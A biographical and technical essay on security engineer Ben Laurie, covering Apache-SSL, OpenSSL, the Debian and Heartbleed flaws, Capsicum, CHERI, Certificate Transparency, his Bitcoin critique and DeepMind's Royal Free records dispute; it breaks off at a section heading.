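# Ben Laurie: from Apache-SSL and OpenSSL to Google, DeepMind and verifiable claims about AI

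## Code that anyone can read: Apache-SSL, OpenSSL and the problem of faulty software

Ben Laurie is an English software engineer who works on computer security and cryptography. He wrote Apache-SSL, which added encryption to the Apache web server, and helped found OpenSSL, a library of encryption code that much of the web still uses. He later led Certificate Transparency at Google, became head of security and transparency at the AI company DeepMind in 2016, and co-wrote a 2020 report with 58 others on how AI developers can make claims that outsiders can check. Much of this work bears on how people can rely on a computer system that somebody else wrote or runs without just taking that person's word for it.

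Laurie's early work concerns the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". When a browser opens such an address, it uses a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security) to encrypt its traffic with the website. TLS was formerly called SSL, and the older name survives in the names of many programs. Encryption alone does not make a connection safe, because the browser could have an encrypted connection to an impostor. The website therefore presents a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to that website. The site publishes this key and keeps a matching private key secret. Anyone can use the public key to check that a message came from the holder of the private key.

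Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser has a list of the authorities it trusts. To sign a certificate, the authority computes a hash of its contents, a short value that changes if the contents change, and applies its private key to the hash. The browser computes the hash again and uses the authority's public key to check the signature against it. If someone has altered a single letter of the website's name, the hashes differ and the check fails.

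### Apache-SSL

In 1995, when a group of volunteers was developing Apache, a free web server, the US government treated strong cryptography as a munition and restricted its export. According to Apache's own account, on 17 May 1995 a representative of NCSA, the American supercomputing centre whose server program Apache grew out of, asked the group to take old copies of that program off its website. Those copies contained no encryption, but they did contain hooks, places where a user could attach a separately published encryption library. Under National Security Agency rules, even hooks were illegal to export. Apache had inherited the same code, so the group withdrew every version of its own server before 0.6.5, writing in its notice that "It kind of sickens us that we had to do it."

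The American rules did not bind people abroad. Eric Young, in Australia, had worked with Tim Hudson to write SSLeay, a free implementation of SSL. Laurie, in England, wrote the code that joined SSLeay to Apache and published it as patches, which are lists of changes that a user applies to Apache's source code before compiling it. The combination was called Apache-SSL.

Patent law also obstructed Americans. RSA, the public-key method on which SSL then relied, was under patent in the United States until September 2000, so an American could import Young's code and still lack the right to run the RSA part of it. In a November notice, *SSL-encrypted apache web server available for beta-test* (1995), the American internet provider Sameer Parekh offered a workaround that bundled Apache, Laurie's interfaces, SSLeay and RSAREF, a library from the company that controlled RSA. RSAREF's licence allowed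 only non-commercial use, so a shop could not use the bundle to take card payments. Parekh also restricted the download to people in the United States.

Patches were also awkward to maintain, because Laurie had to refit them to each new release of Apache. Early versions of Apache-SSL could not serve encrypted and ordinary pages from the same server. In 1998 Ralf Engelschall, another Apache developer, reworked Laurie's code into mod_ssl, a plug-in module that Apache later adopted as a standard part. In *An Interview with Ben Laurie* (Farrow, 2013), Laurie said that hardly anyone still used Apache-SSL, because its derivative now came with Apache. (The interview's biographical note credits Apache-SSL with more than half of the world's secure websites, but by then this was true only of its descendants, if at all.) Laurie was also a founding director of the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit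 that has looked after the server since 1999.

### How OpenSSL began

Both Apache-SSL and mod_ssl depended on SSLeay, a free toolkit written by Young and Hudson. In 1998 the two decided to leave C2Net, which sold a secure web server based on Apache, for RSA, which sold a commercial SSL toolkit. They would no longer work on SSLeay, and nobody knew who would maintain it.

Mark Cox, an Apache developer, recalls in an anniversary post by OpenSSL (2018) that he and Engelschall discussed a successor to SSLeay in October 1998, at the first Apache conference in San Francisco. On 16 December they set up a mailing list for a project called OpenTLS and invited Stephen Henson, a British expert on SSLeay. About two days later, Laurie independently announced a new version of SSLeay. C2Net had planned to wait for a release with significant new features, but in *C2Net announces OpenSSL Project* (1998) Parekh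 wrote that Laurie's announcement had "forced our hand". The project went public on 23 December. Its founders changed the name to OpenSSL at the last minute because few people had yet heard of TLS.

The two efforts merged over Christmas. Laurie (1999), in *ANNOUNCE*, blamed "unfortunate coincidences and misunderstandings" and denied that they had ever really competed. Parekh's wording suggests that at least one side had felt some competition. Henson was involved in both efforts, as a guest of Cox and Engelschall and as Laurie's partner, which may partly explain why the merger took only days.

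The five core participants were Laurie, Cox, Engelschall, Henson and Paul Sutton, and all but Henson were core Apache developers. They also copied Apache's form of government, in which the core participants jointly controlled the project's direction and could invite others on merit. C2Net donated the code they started from and employed Cox and Sutton, but it did not manage the project. Anyone could copy the full source tree, follow each change by mailing list and send in corrections.

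### Many eyes

In a 2005 book chapter, *Open Source and Security*, Laurie disputed the popular argument that this openness makes software safer because thousands of people can look for mistakes. The open-source advocate Eric Raymond had summed up that argument in a slogan about many eyes making all bugs shallow. Laurie accepted that many eyes help to fix a flaw once somebody has found it, but he doubted that they help much in finding it, because most users never open the source code and most of those who do lack the training to spot a security hole.

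The chapter's argument depends on the distinction between reliability and security. Reliable software does what people expect when they operate it as expected, while secure software does so under all circumstances, including those an attacker contrives. Ordinary use reveals ordinary bugs because something visibly breaks, but a security hole may cause no visible failure until someone goes looking for it.

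Laurie's evidence was OpenSSL itself. He had put off reviewing its security, partly because the code was big and messy and partly, he admitted, because he was sure he would find something. He began only when DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the US Air Force paid for the work. He found exploitable holes, then agonised for at least a month over whether to publish or finish the review first. Meanwhile, another developer fixed one of the holes without recognising it as a security problem, and someone else reported another as a bug. Laurie published in the summer of 2002. Many administrators did not install the fixes, and a worm soon spread through unpatched machines.

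Laurie, one of OpenSSL's five founders, did not read its code through for security holes until he had a military contract. This counts against the argument that many eyes will find the flaws in open code, but it does not favour secret code. Laurie pointed out that attackers seldom find holes by reading source code. Someone had found a serious flaw in Apache by sending the server thousands of copies of the letter A and watching it misbehave, a method that works equally well on a closed program. Hiding the code does not hide the repairs either. The researcher Halvar Flake had a tool that compared a program before and after a correction, and he claimed he could produce a working attack within one to eight hours. In Laurie's view, open code lets users judge how carefully the author works, and lets them repair the program, or hire someone to repair it, when the author will not.

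### The Debian flaw

That power to repair led to a serious failure in Debian, a free operating system whose maintainers package other people's programs and often modify them. An encryption key is only as secure as the randomness used to generate it. OpenSSL keeps a pool of unpredictable data, and it has one function that mixes new data into the pool and another that draws random bytes from it. Russ Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, traced the failure to a nearly identical line in each function. The drawing function didn't need the line, which only added whatever was already in the memory supplied by the calling program, on the assumption that this was harmless. But the mixing function relied on its version of the line to add new data to the pool.

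Valgrind, a tool that detects programs reading memory that was never set, flagged both, and Kurt Roeckx, a Debian developer, removed them. After that, OpenSSL on Debian discarded nearly all the unpredictable data that programs fed to it, while still counting the data as received. The only input that still varied much was the process ID, the number that an operating system gives each running program. Because there were only 32,767 process IDs, Debian machines could generate only that many different keys of a given type and size for SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote computers, and an attacker could compute all of them in advance.

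The faulty version entered Debian on 17 September 2006, and the change sat in public code for twenty months before Debian warned users on 13 May 2008. In *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, Weimer (2008) told them to replace every key that the affected versions had made. Luciano Bello, the Debian developer who discovered the fault, seems to have done so by accident, when he noticed that a program meant to produce many prime numbers kept repeating itself. Russ Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have caught the fault, because the output of any single run looked perfectly random and the problem showed only when someone compared one run with another.

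Laurie responded the same day in *The perils of security tools* (Laurie, 2008). He argued that distributors should send their changes to a program's developers instead of patching it privately, and that nobody should fix a bug without understanding it. He wrote that if Debian had submitted this change, the OpenSSL team "would have fallen about laughing" and then explained why it was a terrible idea. He added that OpenSSL already had a setting that silenced the warning safely.

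Edge (2008) reported in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* that Roeckx had in fact asked OpenSSL's developers about the change. In May 2006 he posted the two lines to the project's developer mailing list, said that he did not know what effect removing them would have, and asked for opinions. Nobody objected, and one reply, from an openssl.org address, favoured removal "if it helps with debugging". Laurie countered that Roeckx had used the wrong list and should have written to the team's own address. Edge found that the project's website described the list as the place to discuss OpenSSL's development, and that the documentation did not give the team's address.

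Laurie was right on the narrower point. Roeckx never submitted the finished change for review, and his message did not make clear that he meant to ship it to every Debian user. Russ Cox, who at first read the replies as a go-ahead, conceded that they might have referred to a temporary change for debugging. But he thought the developers had probably answered without looking at the code, and he called the habit of mixing in unset memory mostly "voodoo and wishful thinking". Financial Cryptography's *Case study in risk management* (2008) found failings at several levels, on all sides. The evidence best supports the view that the fault was shared. The code and the question were public and an expert replied, but nobody who understood the two lines read them with the proposed change in mind. By 2018 Roeckx was on OpenSSL's management committee.

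### Heartbleed

Unlike Debian's error, the flaw that became public on 7 April 2014 as Heartbleed was in OpenSSL's own code, and had been there for more than two years. TLS has an optional "heartbeat", which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message along with a statement of its length, and the second sends the same message back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a few bytes, declare them to be about 64,000, and receive those few bytes followed by whatever lay next to them in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key. *How the OpenSSL community was built on Heartbleed* (Ericson, 2026) reproduces the two-line fix, which adds up the sizes of the parts of the message and discards it if the total exceeds what actually arrived.

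About 17 per cent of the web's secure servers were thought to be vulnerable. Robin Seggelmann, a German graduate student, had written the faulty code as a volunteer, and Henson had approved it. Laurie had done neither, but he was still a member of the OpenSSL team and had told Farrow only four months earlier that Google let him spend part of his time on the project. He was therefore among the many people who could have caught the mistake and did not. Schneier (2014) wrote in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that thousands of large companies used the software for free and none took the time to review the code after its release. The Register (2014) counted a core team of four volunteers, who relied on donations and sponsorship.

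Some commentators nonetheless continued to say that open code was inherently more secure. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, replied in *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014) that security depends on whether people actually examine the code, and that they need automated analysis tools as well as manual review. In *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*, Schneier (2020) cited figures from GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, according to which vulnerabilities go undetected for more than four years on average but are usually fixed within little more than a month of disclosure. Those figures closely match Laurie's 2005 claim. Openness speeds up the repair of vulnerabilities much more than their discovery.

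Money seems to help people find faults. Within weeks of Heartbleed, Google, IBM, Facebook, Microsoft and others had pledged $3.9 million over three years to neglected projects, starting with OpenSSL. By 2024 the project had fourteen employees and an income of $5.5 million. Ericson, who works for the OpenSSL Foundation, even calls Heartbleed good for the OpenSSL community.

### Capsicum: less to steal

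Laurie had meanwhile been working on a different answer, which assumes that reviewers will miss things. In the 2013 interview, Farrow asked about reports that the NSA could break SSL. Laurie called the subject "a complete red herring", because an agency that can so easily break into computers has little need to break the encryption. He wanted people to work on the security of operating systems and applications. Heartbleed soon supported his view by exposing private keys without weakening any cipher.

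On an ordinary computer, a program runs with all the powers of the person who starts it. An attacker who uses a malformed picture to take over a photo viewer can therefore read that person's letters and send them elsewhere. In 2010, Laurie, Robert Watson of Cambridge University, Jonathan Anderson and Kris Kennaway presented Capsicum, a system they had designed to remove the powers that a program does not need. It relies on capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each let a program use one resource only in stated ways.

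Take a program whose whole job is to read one file and count the words in it. Under Capsicum the work goes as follows.

1. The program, or the parent program that starts it, opens the file in the usual way. The operating system hands back a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file.
2. Capsicum attaches permissions to that descriptor. Here the only permission is to read, so the descriptor has become a capability for reading this one file.
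3. The program enters "capability mode", either by its own request or because its parent put it there.
4. From then on the operating system refuses any request to open a file by name. The program can copy a descriptor that it already holds, with the same permissions or fewer, or accept one from another program with which it may communicate. It has no other way to get at a file.
5. The program reads the file and counts the words.

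Now suppose an attacker writes the file so that it exploits a bug in the word counter. The bug still gives the attacker control of the program, but that control is of very little use, because the program can read only the file the attacker wrote. It has no capability to change that file, open any other, or reach the network.

Developers can adopt Capsicum gradually, because programs that use it can run beside programs that do not. FreeBSD, a free relative of Unix, included it as an experiment in version 9, and Laurie told Farrow that it would be on by default in version 10. Dividing large programs is harder. Capsicum confines whole processes, so a developer who wants to separate the risky part of a web browser from the part that holds passwords must first split them into different processes. It also does not protect the data in a process from flaws in that process's own code. A web server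 needs its private key and its users' data in order to work, and Heartbleed let attackers read them from memory that the server was allowed to use.

### CHERI: pointers with limits

Protection inside a process has to start at a lower level, with pointers. Programs in C, the language of OpenSSL, use pointers to find their data, and a conventional pointer is just a number giving a place in memory. It doesn't record where the data end. If a program asks for 20 bytes of memory and then mistakenly reads 60,000, an ordinary processor will usually allow it.

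CHERI, a processor design from Watson's group at Cambridge and the American research institute SRI International, replaces such pointers with capabilities. Each one carries an address, the lower and upper limits of the memory that it covers, and a set of permissions. A hidden tag marks it as genuine, so a program cannot forge one by writing suitable numbers into memory. The processor checks every access against the limits, and a program that tries to read byte 21 of 20 comes to a stop. Laurie, who worked on CHERI as a visiting fellow, told Farrow that changing the standard C function for reserving memory so that it returned a capability "completely eliminates heap overflow at a single stroke". (The heap is the region from which programs reserve memory as they run.)

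Heartbleed is a useful test of that claim. A reply of 64,000 bytes would have run past the end of the block that held the incoming message, and the processor would have halted the program before it sent anything. The attacker would have crashed a connection, perhaps a server, but would not have stolen any data. However, the protection depends on how tightly the limits are set. If a program reuses one large block for many messages, an attacker could still read the remains of an earlier message inside it.

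Laurie was one of the 21 coauthors of *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* (Watson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025), an article in *Communications of the ACM*. It put memory errors at around two thirds of critical vulnerabilities in every major body of system software, and said that the rate had stayed roughly constant for over twenty years. Companies spent heavily on manual review and automated tools over those years, so the finding is a discouraging answer to Bellovin's advice. Rewriting everything in a safer language such as Rust would remove most memory errors, but billions of lines of C and C++ are in use, and the longer version of the article cites an industry estimate of about $1 trillion for every billion lines rewritten. CHERI is attractive because it can protect much of the old code without a rewrite, though it requires new processors.

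In the article, the coauthors call for memory-safety standards, but do not ask governments or companies to adopt CHERI in particular. The standards would provide a common vocabulary, neutral between technologies and vendors, in which a buyer can demand memory safety and a seller can show that a product has it. A requirement for "strong memory safety" might then be met with Rust, with C running on CHERI, or with mathematical proof that the code contains no memory-safety errors. The coauthors also want graded levels of assurance and separate guidance for new and existing systems. They argue that the market rewards cheaper, weaker products because a manufacturer pays for safer design at once, while the cost of a break-in falls later and mostly on others. Without an agreed definition of memory safety, a regulator or an insurer cannot easily correct this. One sample rule in the article would require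 strong memory safety in all networking equipment shipped after 2034.

Several coauthors had helped to build CHERI, and others worked for Arm, Microsoft, Google and the chip company SCI Semiconductor, so Watson and colleagues were not disinterested judges of its readiness. But their timetable is cautious. In early 2025 they described Microsoft's CHERIoT-Ibex, a small processor for connected devices, as in early deployment at several companies. They expected developers to use CHERI and Rust selectively in new security-critical systems until 2027, while ordinary products relied on protections that an attacker can sometimes get past by guessing. On that schedule, CHERI is still a technology for specialised devices in 2026, and strong memory safety will not reach nearly all new systems until the period from 2038 to 2047.

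## Public logs: Google and Certificate Transparency

Laurie spent years at Google working on the main weakness of web certificates, which are meant to protect visitors from impostor websites. He had worked there for seven years when Farrow interviewed him in late 2013, so he joined in about 2006. His main project in 2013 was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that authorities have issued.

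Browsers trust several hundred certificate authorities, and any one of them can issue a certificate for any website. Even if a bank chooses its own authority carefully, another authority that is careless or dishonest can sign a certificate that pairs the bank's name with an impostor's key. Browsers will accept that certificate because its signature is valid.

### DigiNotar

On 28 August 2011, attackers used a false certificate for Google's websites to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. The certificate came from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had been hacked. In a 2014 article, *Certificate Transparency*, Laurie wrote that DigiNotar had known of the break-in since at least 19 July. Investigators counted at least 531 false certificates, but the full number may never be known because DigiNotar had no record of some of them. The company was bankrupt by 20 September.

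Browser makers had to reject all of DigiNotar's certificates, including the genuine ones. The Dutch government relied on some of these, and for a while the Dutch could not buy or sell cars, clear customs electronically or purchase electricity on the international market.

Laurie wanted to make false certificates impossible to hide. He did not expect better security at the certificate authorities to solve the problem, since nobody knows how to build a system that is completely safe from attack. Any remedy also had to be practical for Google's browser, Chrome. It had to work for every website, allow gradual adoption, add almost no delay and avoid giving users new warnings to interpret. It also could not require everyone to trust another organisation.

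He found that the existing proposals failed these tests. With "pinning", a website tells browsers in advance which certificates to accept, but a site that loses its key is unreachable until the pin expires. Notary services scan the web and report whether they have seen a certificate before, but they cannot distinguish a false certificate from one the site has just renewed. Other proposals put the information in signed records in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. Users would then have to trust the companies that run the directory, and Laurie thought those companies had a worse security record than the certificate authorities.

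### From the authority to the log

Laurie began work on Certificate Transparency in 2011 with two Google colleagues, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper. In June 2013 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued their design as an experimental standard, RFC 6962, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013). In that version, the system usually works as follows.

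1. Before it issues a certificate, the authority sends a draft to one or more logs. The draft contains a marker that makes browsers reject it, so nobody can use it as a real certificate.
2. Each log checks that the draft comes from a recognised authority and returns a signed certificate timestamp. This is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period, now usually 24 hours.
3. The authority puts these timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
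4. When a browser connects to the site, it checks the authority's signature and then the logs' signatures on the timestamps. If the timestamps are missing, it refuses the connection. It does not have to contact the logs, so the page loads without extra delay.
5. The website's owner, or a monitoring service that the owner uses, reads each new entry in the logs. If a certificate appears that the owner did not request, the owner asks the authority to revoke it.

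The promise in step 2 was a compromise. Laurie and his colleagues had first wanted every certificate to carry proof that it was already in a log. But a log runs on computers in several places, which must agree on the order of the entries before the log can supply that proof. During a network failure this could take hours or even days, which certificate authorities would not accept. The designers settled on a promise because a log can sign one almost at once.

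Langley admitted on the blog ImperialViolet (2012) that this only moved the problem. Instead of worrying that an authority would fail to publish a certificate, people now had to worry that a log would break its promise to publish it. The answer was to build the log so that outsiders could check it.

### A tree of eight certificates

Each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value commits to every entry below it. For a log of eight certificates, the operator hashes each one to get h1 to h8, then hashes neighbouring pairs together, so that h1 and h2 give h12. Two more rounds leave a single hash, the root, which the operator signs and publishes.

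```
                      root
               /                \
          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
      h12       h34          h56       h78
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

An auditor who has certificate 3 wants to check whether it is in the log. The operator sends three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor computes h3 from the certificate and hashes it with h4 to get h34. Hashing h12 with h34 gives h1234, and hashing h1234 with h5678 gives the root. If this matches the root the operator signed, the certificate is in the log. The operator cannot make up three hashes that lead from a certificate that is not in the log to the right root, because nobody knows how to work backwards through SHA-256, the hash function the standard prescribes.

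If the operator secretly replaces certificate 3 with a different one, h3 changes, which changes h34, h1234 and the root. The operator has already signed the old root, so anyone who kept a copy of it can show that the log has changed.

These proofs stay short because doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to a proof. When Laurie spoke to Farrow, the log contained 2.5 million certificates, which is between 2²¹ and 2²², so a proof needed at most 22 hashes, or 704 bytes. Looking for false certificates takes much more work. Laurie told Farrow that finding every certificate for a particular site requires going through the entire log.

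An honest log also gets a new root whenever it grows, so auditors need a way to tell growth from tampering. For example, suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had six certificates. That root was the hash of h1234 and h56. After adding two more certificates, the operator sends the auditor h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor hashes the first two together and checks that the result is the old root. Then the auditor hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, hashes h1234 with that, and checks that the result is the new root. Both calculations use the same h1234 and h56, so the first six certificates must be the same in both versions. If the operator had removed or altered one of them, no set of hashes would pass both checks.

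### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of a log under one name. An attacker who controlled both a certificate authority and a log could show a victim's browser a version that includes a false certificate for a bank, and show the bank a version without it. Each version would be a valid Merkle tree, so neither the browser nor the bank could detect the deception from its own copy.

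Anyone who compares the two can easily prove the fraud, because the operator has signed two roots that cannot belong to the same log. Laurie and colleagues therefore wanted everyone who uses the logs to "gossip", or exchange the signed roots they have seen. Laurie later suggested that browsers and websites could swap a few roots whenever they connected for some other purpose. The 2013 standard left the method to a separate document, which never became a standard. Privacy is also a problem, because asking a log about a certificate can reveal which site the user has visited.

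Browsers reduce the danger by requiring timestamps from at least two logs. An attacker must then control or deceive every log that timestamped the certificate, as well as the authority. This makes a split log much harder to exploit, but the protection depends on the logs being independent rather than on mathematical proof. Laurie's claim that the logs do not need to be trusted is therefore too strong for an ordinary browser, which accepts a log's promise when it connects and usually leaves the checking to others.

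### Bitcoin and the problem of agreement

Some people proposed storing website keys in Bitcoin's ledger, which is also public and built from hashes. Laurie had criticized Bitcoin for years. He objected to how its users agree on a single version of the ledger.

Any digital currency must stop people from spending the same coin twice, so its users have to agree on which payment came first. A fixed group could vote, but anyone can join or leave Bitcoin at any time, so a cheat could vote under many names. Bitcoin therefore relies on computing work instead of votes. Participants called miners compete to add batches of payments to a chain. Each addition takes a great deal of computation, and users accept the chain with the most work behind it.

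In *Decentralised currencies are probably impossible (but let's at least make them efficient)*, a paper circulating by 2013, Laurie argued that there is no known way to reach agreement in a group whose membership is open and changing. Computational work can safely replace votes only if honest miners control more than half of all the world's computing power, and Bitcoin's miners had a tiny fraction of it. Laurie admitted that his own proposed currency had the same flaw, but said it would at least fail "in an energy efficient way".

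He later made the argument through a thought experiment in *Electronic money* (2014), a message to a British mailing list. An "Evil Genius" with a great many computers spends a year secretly building a longer chain than everyone else's. When the genius publishes it, Bitcoin's rules require users to accept it, and a year of payments disappears. Users could defend against this with checkpoints, which declare part of the history final, but Laurie wrote that the people who set the checkpoints are then a central authority.

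Laurie told Farrow that he had heard two replies. The first was that the attacker needs more than half of the computing power, because the existing chain has a head start. Laurie agreed, but said this only changed the amount, which was still far less than half of the world's total. The second was that nobody would make money from such an attack. Laurie answered that an attacker might have other motives.

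Peter Fairbrother, another member of the mailing list, made a better case. He argued that all the ordinary computers in the world could not match the specialised chips that Bitcoin's miners used, and that an attacker's chips would be out of date within a year. He added that Bitcoin's users would refuse a chain that wiped out a year of payments, even if the rules said to accept it. Laurie replied that they would then not be using the system that Bitcoin was supposed to be. Fairbrother said that these users were not terribly centralised, and Laurie answered that they "aren't terribly decentralised, either".

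Laurie was right that Bitcoin's written rules do not secure it by themselves. Its security also depends on the cost of an attack and on people who would reject its result. Those defences have worked so far, since nobody has rewritten a year of Bitcoin's history. Laurie's argument does not show that they must eventually fail.

A certificate log avoids the difficulty because it does not need to choose between conflicting entries. If two authorities issue certificates for the same bank, both certificates go into the log, and the bank decides which one is false. The log needs no miners because a known operator puts the entries in order and signs the result. Laurie also suggested a currency run by known parties, and *Centrally Banked Cryptocurrencies* (2015) took up the idea. In that design, a central bank lets named institutions check payments and can hold them to account if they cheat.

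### What the logs have caught and missed

Google opened its first log in March 2013. From January 2015, Chrome required logging for extended validation certificates, for which the authority also checks the owner's legal identity. According to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* page, the requirement now covers every publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April 2018. Apple introduced a similar rule in October 2018. Firefox followed in February 2025 on desktop and in November 2025 on Android.

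The logs proved useful long before every browser required them. On 14 September 2015, an authority owned by the security company Symantec issued extended validation certificates for Google's own domain without Google's permission. Google found them in the logs within three days, and Symantec revoked them. Symantec said its staff had made them for testing, and at first counted 23 such certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs, and the total eventually reached 187. From June 2016 Chrome required logging for all new Symantec certificates, and in 2018, after further failures by Symantec, it stopped trusting the company's certificates altogether.

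In the DigiNotar case, outsiders had to rely on the authority's own incomplete records. Symantec's first count was also too low, but this time outsiders could correct it.

The certificates for 1.1.1.1 show how the system can fail when nobody checks the logs. Cloudflare, an American internet company, uses that address for a public service that translates website names into numerical addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for it without Cloudflare's permission. They were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders pointed them out. Fina said they came from internal testing, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's Safari did not accept Fina's certificates, but Microsoft's Windows did.

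Cloudflare operates a log and offers its customers alerts about new certificates, but it missed twelve certificates for one of its best-known services. It admitted that its own alerts had failed to cover certificates for IP addresses, and that it received too many notices to review by hand. A small business that has never heard of the logs is unlikely to do better.

### The eMudhra keys

A different kind of failure came to light on 17 October 2026, when a researcher told the browser makers that eight signing keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, were easy to guess. Six were for signing website certificates and two for certificates that vouch for software. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) explains the fault. In the cryptography eMudhra used, a private key is a number *d*, and the public key is a fixed point on a curve added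 to itself *d* times. Finding *d* from the public key is practically impossible if *d* is a random number of about 116 digits. One of eMudhra's private keys was 4 and the largest was 237, so anyone could find all eight by trying each number from 1 upwards.

The Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026) reported the company's explanation that a script error had created the weak keys. eMudhra said it had found no evidence of misuse, but Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) warned that anyone could have used the keys to forge a certificate for any website.

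The logs provided some reassurance. To get Chrome to accept a forged certificate, a forger would have needed timestamps from the logs, and the certificate would then have appeared in them. No website certificate signed with any of the eight keys ever appeared in the logs. Helme accepted Google's conclusion that Chrome could not have trusted a forgery by default.

That reassurance does not apply to software that never checks for timestamps, such as curl, a common tool for downloading files, and most programs written in languages such as Python and Java. A forger who attacked only such programs had no reason to submit anything to a log. Many of these programs also do not check whether an authority has revoked a certificate, so they remain at risk until someone updates their list of trusted authorities. In *4 real?* (2026), published on 30 October, Cloudflare was still tracking attempted attacks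 and exposed systems.

A log would not have identified a forgery as false either. It checks that a certificate has a valid signature from a recognised authority, and a forgery made with eMudhra's real key would have passed. Only the website's owner could have known that nobody had ordered it. The weak keys were in principle easier to find, since the public keys had been available since April 2025 and the test takes less than a second. But nothing about the certificates looked unusual, and apparently nobody thought to try such small numbers for about eighteen months. Laurie had long doubted that publishing code means many people will look for its flaws, and the same doubt applies to public keys.

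The timestamps later gave Chrome a way to reject an authority's new certificates without cutting off the sites that already had them. eMudhra said that it would leave the global certificate business, but it did not satisfy Google that its other keys were safe. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) therefore announced that Chrome would reject certificates under eMudhra's remaining root if their earliest timestamp was later than 16 November 2026. An authority, or anyone who has stolen its key, can write a false date on a certificate but cannot backdate an independent log's signature.

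### Building the log into the certificate

In 2024 Laurie, Langley, Kasper and Al Cutter, another Google engineer, received the Levchin Prize, an award for cryptography with a large practical effect. They received it "for creating and deploying Certificate Transparency at scale", in reference to the original version of the system. The industry did not adopt the revised standard, RFC 9162, which was published in December 2021 with Laurie again as first-named author.

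Laurie had also suggested other uses for such logs. For example, a log of downloadable programs would make it harder to give a single victim a doctored copy without anyone else seeing it. DeepMind later planned a similar log for hospital data.

The next change to web certificates is a response to quantum computers, which could one day forge the signatures that certificates now use. Signatures designed to resist them are much larger. One standard type takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common type today, and a browser receives several signatures each time it connects to a site. Merkle Tree Certificates avoid most of this extra data. The certificate authority enters many websites' names and keys in a log and signs the tree as a whole. Each site presents its own entry with the few hashes that connect it to the root.

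Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, reports that Google plans to have these certificates in use by the end of 2027. A website will get one version immediately and a faster version a couple of hours later, which is small because the browser can obtain the signed tree in advance. The faster version is close to what Laurie and his colleagues first wanted, a certificate that includes proof of its place in the log. The authorities had refused to accept the wait for that proof, but software can now fetch and install certificates automatically, so a site can use the first version until the second is ready.

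An authority will not be able to issue a valid Merkle Tree Certificate without logging it. Someone will still have to read the log to find false certificates, but even those that nobody notices will expire sooner, because Apple has said it will accept Merkle Tree Certificates for at most seven days. The limit also applies to honest websites. According to Ristić, a site that tries to renew its certificate on the fourth day will have only three days to fix the problem if the renewal fails.

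## Auditable use of data: DeepMind and the hospital records

In July 2016 Laurie moved from Google to DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought two years earlier, as head of security and transparency. DeepMind was then in a public row over hospital records, and Business Insider's *Google DeepMind has a new head of security* (2016) linked the appointment to it. The article quoted an unnamed person in the AI industry who thought the company wanted Laurie "mostly for his integrity" but guessed that it was sending a signal rather than acting on conviction. At DeepMind Laurie set out to do for medical records roughly what Certificate Transparency does for certificates.

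### The Royal Free records

The records came from the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several public hospitals. In July 2015 its clinicians approached DeepMind about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function with few early symptoms. Doctors detect it mainly from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The National Health Service (NHS) already had a standard algorithm for spotting the rise, but hours could pass before a busy doctor looked up the result. DeepMind built Streams, an app that did not use AI but sent the warning straight to a clinician's phone.

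To test Streams, the trust gave DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients. The transfer took place in October and November 2015, according to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), a group of outsiders DeepMind appointed to scrutinise its health work. Nobody asked the patients or told them. The public learned the scale of the transfer in April 2016 from an investigation by Hal Hodson in *New Scientist*.

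The trust and DeepMind relied on British rules that let a hospital share a patient's records without explicit consent if the recipient is helping to care for that patient. Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, challenged this with the trust's own figures. Kidney injury affected about one in six of its in-patients, so DeepMind might have had no part in the care of as many as five in six. The records also covered people who had never had the relevant blood test, had left the hospital years before, or had died. The contract went well beyond the app, allowing DeepMind to build tools for "a range of diagnoses and organ systems", and it did not rule out AI.

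Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who led its health work, rejected the criticism. He said in an interview, reported in IT Pro's *DeepMind's co-founder says access to NHS data is essential*, that the company had good reason to use the records and was only a "processor", an organisation that handles data on another's instructions.

On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner, who enforces Britain's data protection law, found that the trust had broken that law by giving DeepMind the records for testing. She was not satisfied that the testing had a legal basis, and she was concerned about how little patients knew. The trust had to sign an undertaking to put things right. She accepted that DeepMind had been a processor throughout, so her finding was against the trust alone. Suleyman and King (2017) nevertheless admitted in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've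 learned* that DeepMind had underestimated the rules on patient data, had thought too much about clinicians and too little about patients, and needed to do better.

### One blood test

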